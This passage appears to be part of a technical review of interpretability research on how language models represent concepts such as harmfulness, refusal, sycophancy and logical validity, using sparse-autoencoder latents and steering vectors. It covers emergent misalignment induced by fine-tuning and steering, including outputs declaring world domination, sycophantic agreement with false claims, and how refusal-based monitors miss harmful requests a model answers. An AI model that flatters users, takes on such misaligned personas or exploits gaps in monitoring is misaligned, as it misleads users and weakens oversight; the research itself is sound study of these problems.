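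They chose about 30 latents per model by reading the labels of those whose activity had changed most. About 20% of these caused misalignment when used for steering. Latents chosen at random from the same most-changed group almost never did, so the labels helped identify which latents would cause misalignment. But the size of the change in activity didn't predict how well a latent steered. A vector for the change caused by fine-tuning may therefore have its highest cosine similarities with latents that have little to do with misalignment.

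In Qwen and Gemma 2, the latents that caused the most misalignment when added did not repair every fine-tuned model when subtracted. The three strongest latents in Gemma 2 also produced different content: declarations of world domination, strict rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation.

The model's usual assistant character is also a persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links it to a single direction, and finds that prompts asking for another character, and some ordinary conversations, move the model away from the assistant end of that direction. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* instead describes several latents for explaining, answering and giving advice. These latents protect against the misalignment that toxic persona latents drive.

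These findings can both be right. A dense axis has two ends, but a latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs separate latents for the assistant and for the characters at the other end. If the axis were $a - t$, where $a$ and $t$ are perpendicular directions of equal length for an assistant latent and a villain latent, its cosines with them would be 0.71 and −0.71. Steering along the axis would then combine two interventions that researchers could test separately using the latents.

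### Do steering vectors recover the latents for their concepts?

The largest test of matching so far found almost no matches. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla reasons that if a steering vector represents a concept, decomposing it with an SAE should recover the latent for that concept. Shukla tested this in Gemma-2-2B-IT with 950 concepts, four ways of making steering vectors and five layers. In every combination of method and layer, the right latent was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, which was no better than chance after correction for multiple tests.

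With a dictionary of 16,384 latents, a common size for this model, a random ranking would put the right latent in the top 20 for 0.12% of concepts. Out of 950 concepts, 0.12% is about one and 0.4% is about four.

Shukla concludes that changing behaviour is different from representing a concept, and the details support this. Vectors computed directly from activations aligned with some latents, mostly ones for formatting and syntax, so the test could detect alignment. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were nearly perpendicular to the latents for their concepts. One would also expect this given the hundreds of perpendicular vectors that made a model write code.

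Similarly, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that small modules trained to steer Gemma-2-2B toward concepts from AxBench, one of Shukla's two sources, were poor at detecting those concepts. The average AUROC was 0.57 for one kind of module and 0.69 for another.

Concluding that the vectors don't represent their concepts also requires assuming that the labelled latent is the right unit for the concept. Seed dependence, splitting and merging make that assumption doubtful in general. It is more defensible here because AxBench took its 500 concepts from the latents of an SAE for Gemma-2, so each of those concepts had a latent in at least one dictionary. Concepts from the second source, a security benchmark, may have no such latent, and a latent from one layer's SAE may have no counterpart at the other four layers.

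A concept being spread over many latents doesn't explain the result well. If the concept were an equal sum of 35 latents, the labelled one would still be in the top 20 more than half the time. To explain the result, the labelled latent would have to be a small part of the vector, outweighed by many others. Formatting differences between the positive and negative texts could add those other latents.

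Noise seems to be a minor factor. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), mean differences computed from two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.76 with each other in gemma-2-2b, compared with 0.97 or more in seven other models. Even noise of that size would lower the cosine with a fixed latent by only about 13%.

The labels are a more serious concern. They usually come from the texts on which a latent is most active, and *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) warns that such a label may describe when a latent is active but not what it causes. If a latent labeled "legal terms" is actually active on capital letters in contracts, a good vector for legal terms should not match it.

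Researchers could separate these explanations with a control. For each latent, they could compute the mean difference between tokens on which it's active and tokens on which it's inactive, then apply the same top-20 test to the resulting vector. If the test recovers most latents, it works, and Shukla's steering vectors do miss the labelled latents. If it recovers few, it fails even on vectors built from a latent's own activity, so its result for the steering vectors is little evidence that they miss the labelled latents.

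*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reverses the test and judges latents by their cosine with a mean difference for the labelled concept. It calls the mean difference the weakest link in the method, a stand-in for a ground truth that doesn't exist. A low cosine between a vector and a latent can't by itself show which one fails to represent the concept.

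## One concept or two that occur together

Two directions can give the same result on every example a researcher has and still represent different concepts, if the concepts always occur together in those examples. For instance, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) sought clean data by dropping harmful requests that the model was likely to answer and harmless requests that it was likely to refuse. Among the remaining requests, harmfulness and refusal almost always occurred together. A difference of means from such data could be called a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction, and no test on the same data can show which name is right.

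Conversely, one concept can give two directions because the prompt format or token position differs. Braun and colleagues changed only the format and got cosines as low as 0.07. The remedy for both problems is a crossed design, which varies each factor while holding the other fixed.

### How correlated labels merge two directions

Suppose harmfulness moves activations by $a$ and refusal moves them by $b$, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and equally long. Half of the requests are harmful, the model refuses half, and the correlation between the two labels is $\varphi$. The share of harmful requests is then higher among refused requests than among answered ones, by exactly $\varphi$. The difference of means for refusal is therefore $b + \varphi a$, the one for harmfulness is $a + \varphi b$, and their cosine is

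$$\frac{2\varphi}{1 + \varphi^2} .$$

If the labels agree on 95% of requests, $\varphi$ is 0.9 and the cosine is 0.99. If they agree on 75%, the cosine is still 0.8. Adding a few requests on which the labels disagree therefore barely lowers the cosine. Researchers have to give all four combinations of the labels equal weight, which makes $\varphi$ zero.

### Crossing harmfulness with refusal

In this invented example, harmfulness adds $(2, 0)$ to the activation and refusal adds $(0, 1)$. The table shows the difference in average activation between each pair of groups.

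| Groups compared | What varies | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful, answered harmless | Both | $(2, 1)$ |
| Refused harmful, answered harmful | Refusal | $(0, 1)$ |
| Refused harmless, answered harmless | Refusal | $(0, 1)$ |
| Refused harmful, refused harmless | Harmfulness | $(2, 0)$ |
| Answered harmful, answered harmless | Harmfulness | $(2, 0)$ |
| Answered harmful, refused harmless | Both, in opposite senses | $(2, -1)$ |

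"Refusal directions" usually come from the contrast in the top row. Here, that contrast produces a direction with a cosine of 0.89 with harmfulness and only 0.45 with refusal. Cones of refusal directions extracted from such data may also include directions for harmfulness.

In a real model, the two contrasts that isolate refusal may differ. Let $m$ be a group's average activation, with $H$ for harmful, $S$ for harmless, $R$ for refused and $A$ for answered. The interaction is

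$$I = (m_{HR} - m_{HA}) - (m_{SR} - m_{SA}) .$$

If $I$ is zero, refusal changes the activation in the same way for both kinds of request. If $I$ is large, a single refusal direction averages two different changes.

Requests with the same label can still differ in how dangerous they seem to the model. If a model refuses whatever seems dangerous enough, the harmful requests it refuses will seem more dangerous than those it answers, so the contrast between them will include apparent danger as well as refusal. The harmless requests that a model refuses, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program, are also unusual. It's better to vary refusal by a method unrelated to danger, as Wang and colleagues did by instructing the model to refuse everything. Ying and colleagues' instruction to pretend to be dishonest similarly separates literal truth from honesty toward the user.

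### Evidence that models separate harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful and harmless requests, including both refused and answered examples of each. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that follow the request. At each position, they checked whether the activations for answered harmful requests and refused harmless requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones.

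| Exceptions | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answered harmful requests | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Refused harmless requests | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations therefore grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request and by the model's behaviour at the end of the prompt.

A model with only one concept could produce this pattern. Suppose it estimates how dangerous a request is, the estimate picks up noise between the two positions, and refusal depends on the later value. By definition, the later value was wrong for the exceptions. The earlier value would usually be right for them, so they would switch groups, as Zhao and colleagues observed.

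Zhao and colleagues' steering experiment is harder to explain this way. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone couldn't distinguish the two. They therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was supposed to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

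In Zhao and colleagues' example of a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If that direction were a later estimate of danger, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely, so this is good evidence that the two directions represent different concepts. An unchanged "No" is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the refusal direction had no effect.

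It is less clear what the refusal direction represents. A commenter on the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may simply promote words that models have learned to use when refusing. Replacing "Certainly" and "No" with neutral symbols would test this. The harmfulness direction should still change the answer, but a direction that only promotes those words should not.

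The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. This adds little to the evidence that they represent different concepts if, as the method suggests, one was extracted at the end of the request and the other at the end of the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues also varied refusal by fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions. This changed the models' behaviour but had little effect on their representation of harmfulness. Fine-tuning gives a cleaner contrast than selecting exceptions because the requests stay the same. The distinction between harmfulness and refusal also matters for monitoring, since a detector based on refusal would miss harmful requests that the model answers. In Qwen2, a detector based on harmfulness identified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, identified 17.8%.

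Harmfulness may be more than one concept, because its direction varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did. Training can also change how closely harmfulness and refusal are linked. *HARC* (2026) reports a fine-tuning method that couples them to make models safer.

### Refusals for lack of knowledge and for safety

Son and colleagues matched their prompts by topic, but they kept only sets in which all six models refused both the unanswerable and the inappropriate prompt and answered both counterparts. The models therefore refused a prompt exactly when it was unanswerable or inappropriate, so these data do not separate refusal from the reason for it.

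The cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 between the two refusal directions could come from the act of refusing or from an earlier signal that something is wrong with the request. Distinguishing these explanations would require unanswerable questions that the models answered anyway.

In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) tested models on impossible questions. Some asked for mathematical values that don't exist, such as the cotangent of −540°, and others asked for the result of code that can only produce an error. Models often answered anyway, but before they began to write, a single direction separated impossible questions from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.94. That direction's average cosine with the direction for safety refusals was 0.087.

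That cosine depends heavily on how the impossibility direction is computed. Du and Hu first removed the 100 directions along which activations for answerable questions varied most. Without this step, the average cosine was 0.24, and it reached 0.78 in one case. They attribute the difference to shared topic and format. This is plausible, but the step may also have removed some real overlap between the concepts.

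They also held the kind of question fixed and varied the behaviour, by comparing impossible questions that the model flagged as invalid with ones that it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction and 0.08 with the safety direction. They couldn't extract a direction for outright refusal of impossible questions because the models almost never refused them, and no analysis of the other groups in a crossed design can replace an empty one.

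Steering Mistral-7B along the impossibility direction changed how often it treated questions as invalid by 33 to 44 percentage points more than steering along random directions did. It hardly changed how often the model explicitly refused. So a model can represent a reason to refuse, and even act on it, without refusing.

Together, the two studies suggest that most of the similarity Son and colleagues found comes from refusal. Both their contrasts include a refusal, but Du and Hu's impossibility contrast mostly doesn't. If each of Son and colleagues' directions is a shared refusal part plus a perpendicular part for its own ground, a cosine of 0.75 means the refusal part is about 1.7 times as long as the perpendicular part. This is only a rough estimate, because the studies also differ in their questions and in how they processed the activations.

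Son and colleagues suggest that models specify the reason for a refusal only in the last layers. As evidence, they projected each layer's difference between refused and answered prompts onto a direction specific to knowledge refusals, and the two kinds of refusal separated only near the end. But they did not normalize the differences, and activations usually grow larger with depth, so any separation would look larger in late layers. Their probes also transferred unequally between the two kinds of refusal from the early layers on. It seems more likely that the model detects the reason early, since a refusal must have some basis, and that the last layers put the reason into words. At the final layer, the difference between the two directions favours words such as "presently" at one end and "privacy" and "illegal" at the other.

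### Agreement and correctness

A crossed design can still mislead if researchers name a direction after one group rather than the factors that define it. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) gave models questions and a user's claim about each answer. They called repeating a true claim genuine agreement and repeating a false one sycophantic agreement, and extracted a difference-of-means direction for each. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the two directions was about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25. They concluded that the two behaviours have distinct representations.

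But two ordinary concepts, agreement and correctness, would be enough to produce this result. Let agreement move the activation by $a$ and correctness by $c$, with the two perpendicular. If all four combinations are equally common, comparing genuine agreement with the other three groups gives a direction along $a + c$. Comparing sycophantic agreement with the rest gives one along $a - c$. Their cosine is

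$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert c\rVert^2} .$$

A cosine of 0.99 means $c$ is 7% as long as $a$, and a cosine of 0.07 means it is 93% as long. The directions would therefore move apart like this if the model represented agreement throughout and computed correctness only in the middle layers.

The same account predicts the steering results. Adding the sycophantic direction raised sycophantic agreement by 17 percentage points on average across layers, while the other behaviours changed by about one point at most. Adding $a - c$ pushes the model toward agreement and away from correctness. Both effects favour repeating a false claim, but they cancel when the claim is true, because agreeing is then also correct. Testing for an interaction between agreement and correctness would show whether sycophantic agreement involves anything beyond these two concepts.

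Vennemeyer and colleagues have better evidence that praise is separate from agreement. They varied praise independently of whether the claim was correct, and the praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with the directions for both kinds of agreement.

### When the model blends two concepts

Two concepts can have similar directions even when the data separates them, because the model itself conflates them. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied this with 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, but its conclusion is implausible. Each of the 64 logical forms had equal numbers of plausible and implausible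 conclusions.

Qwen2.5-32B judged validity with these accuracies when it answered without writing out its reasoning:

| Argument | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 67.5% | 98.0% |

On average, the model was 34.8 percentage points more accurate when plausibility pointed to the right answer. This gap would be zero if plausibility had no influence and 100 if plausibility alone determined the answer. It fell to 9.6 points when the model reasoned step by step.

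The researchers then extracted a difference-of-means vector for validity, and another for plausibility from a separate task in which the models judged single statements true or false. In their two main models, the cosine between these vectors was 0.48 to 0.64. The vectors for two control concepts had cosines between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity vector. Adding the plausibility vector also changed the models' judgements of validity, and adding the validity vector changed their judgements of plausibility.

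Better data would remove the similarity if the researchers' data had caused it. But if the model learned the association in training, the similarity correctly describes the model, and forcing the vectors apart would hide a real bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the association comes from training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises.

However, they labelled the activations by the model's answers, which partly undoes their balancing. The accuracies above imply that about 70% of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 35% of those it called invalid. If the two concept vectors were otherwise perpendicular and equally long, this imbalance alone would give a cosine of about 0.33. It would also make the cosine rise with the size of the bias, as they found across 57 combinations of model and prompt.

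The bias is smaller when the model is prompted to reason step by step, and the same calculation then gives a cosine of only 0.10. The measured cosines were not significantly lower with these prompts, so the choice of labels can't explain most of the similarity. Another possible source is that "valid" and "true" are both approving verdicts, and the researchers recorded activations just before the model gave its verdict. The control tasks don't rule this out, because labels such as "harmless" are not verdicts of the same kind. Repeating the extraction with neutral answer symbols would help test this possibility.

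Regardless of what the vectors show, the accuracies are evidence that Qwen2.5-32B blends validity with plausibility. They also show that the model has more than one concept, because a model with only a concept of plausibility would have called every argument with a plausible conclusion valid. When the researchers added the difference between the average activations in the two tasks, the bias fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points and overall accuracy hardly changed, so the model could judge validity mostly independently of plausibility.

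### Driving a task and recognising it

Researchers sometimes find two different vectors that could each reasonably be said to represent the same concept. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) examined relations such as antonyms, synonyms and plurals. They gave four models a few examples of a relation followed by a new word, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

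They chose attention heads in two ways. To find heads that cause the model to perform the task, they scrambled the examples in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. They call the summed output of the best heads a function vector. To find heads that represent the relation, they looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, even in different formats. They call the summed output of these heads a concept vector. In every model, the top five heads of each kind were entirely different.

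Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine of 0.90 across all relations.

These cosines don't rule out a shared concept. Unlike a difference of means, a function vector includes everything that the heads contribute in that format. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a format part and a relation part a third as long, and that all the different parts are perpendicular to one another. Two relations in one format then have a cosine of 0.90, while one relation in two formats has a cosine of only 0.10, even though the relation part is identical. Subtracting the average vector for each format would reveal the shared relation part.

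The steering results are consistent with this. Opiełka and colleagues used English prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French, and steered the model toward antonyms. For "salty", the model assigned more probability to the French translation than to the antonym before steering. The table shows which outputs gained the most probability, in percentage points.

| Format of the extraction prompts | Function vector | Concept vector |
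|---|---|---|
| English open questions | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French open questions | Starts of French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from French prompts still produced antonyms, but in French. The one from multiple-choice prompts mainly reproduced the multiple-choice format. Concept vectors promoted the same English word each time, though their effects were usually smaller when the formats matched. They did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Their stability is partly due to how the researchers chose the heads, which was for being stable across these same three formats. Testing them on a format not used to choose the heads would be stricter.

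The name "antonym" fits the concept vector better than the function vector, because the concept vector tracks the relation and encodes less about the format. The function vector is better described as "give an antonym in this format". Harmfulness and refusal differ in a similar way, since harmfulness concerns what the request is and refusal concerns what the model does about it. But the case for calling the concept vector "antonym" is weaker if the model doesn't use it. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that its heads may detect the relation for other heads to act on, or may be a backup that normally does little.

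### Extension and role

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) address a similar naming problem in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief, and a state can meet each one to varying degrees.

| Standard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about claims on which the model should have true beliefs |
| Coherence | It is consistent across negations, logical combinations and rephrasings |
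| Uniformity | Researchers can decode it in the same way across subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it, in the role of a belief, to determine its output |

Accuracy concerns a concept's extension, the set of cases to which it applies. If extension alone distinguished concepts, two directions that sorted every possible input the same way would represent the same concept. Crossed designs look for inputs on which the extensions differ. But researchers can only test accuracy on claims whose truth they know, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that other properties coincide with truth on those claims, such as being true and easy to verify online. Fully crossing truth with these properties would require true claims that nobody can verify, which researchers could not label.

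We can check some claims for coherence even when nobody knows whether they are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that assigns a high probability to its being even should assign a low probability to its being odd. Coherence still doesn't distinguish what is true from what is true in some imaginary world, because both are coherent.

Some concepts coincide in every possible case. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so no crossed design can include a triangle with only one of these properties. A model could still compute the two properties differently and use one for questions about lengths and the other for questions about angles. Only their roles in the model would distinguish them, so comparing two directions requires testing how the model uses each one as well as how accurately each one classifies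 examples.

The role a direction plays in a model is harder to test. Herrmann and Levinstein note that nobody knows the overall algorithm by which a model uses its beliefs, and that true beliefs would help a model deceive as well as inform. Two directions can also share an effect without playing the same role. The harmfulness and refusal directions both make a model refuse, and the difference between them appeared only when the model was asked about harm.

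Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity for practical reasons, because researchers could hardly use a representation that they had to find again for every subject. The requirement doesn't concern extension or role. If a model had one truth direction for cities and another for numbers, each might still play the role of truth in its own subject. Herrmann and Levinstein write that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. In that case, two perpendicular truth directions would represent the same concept.
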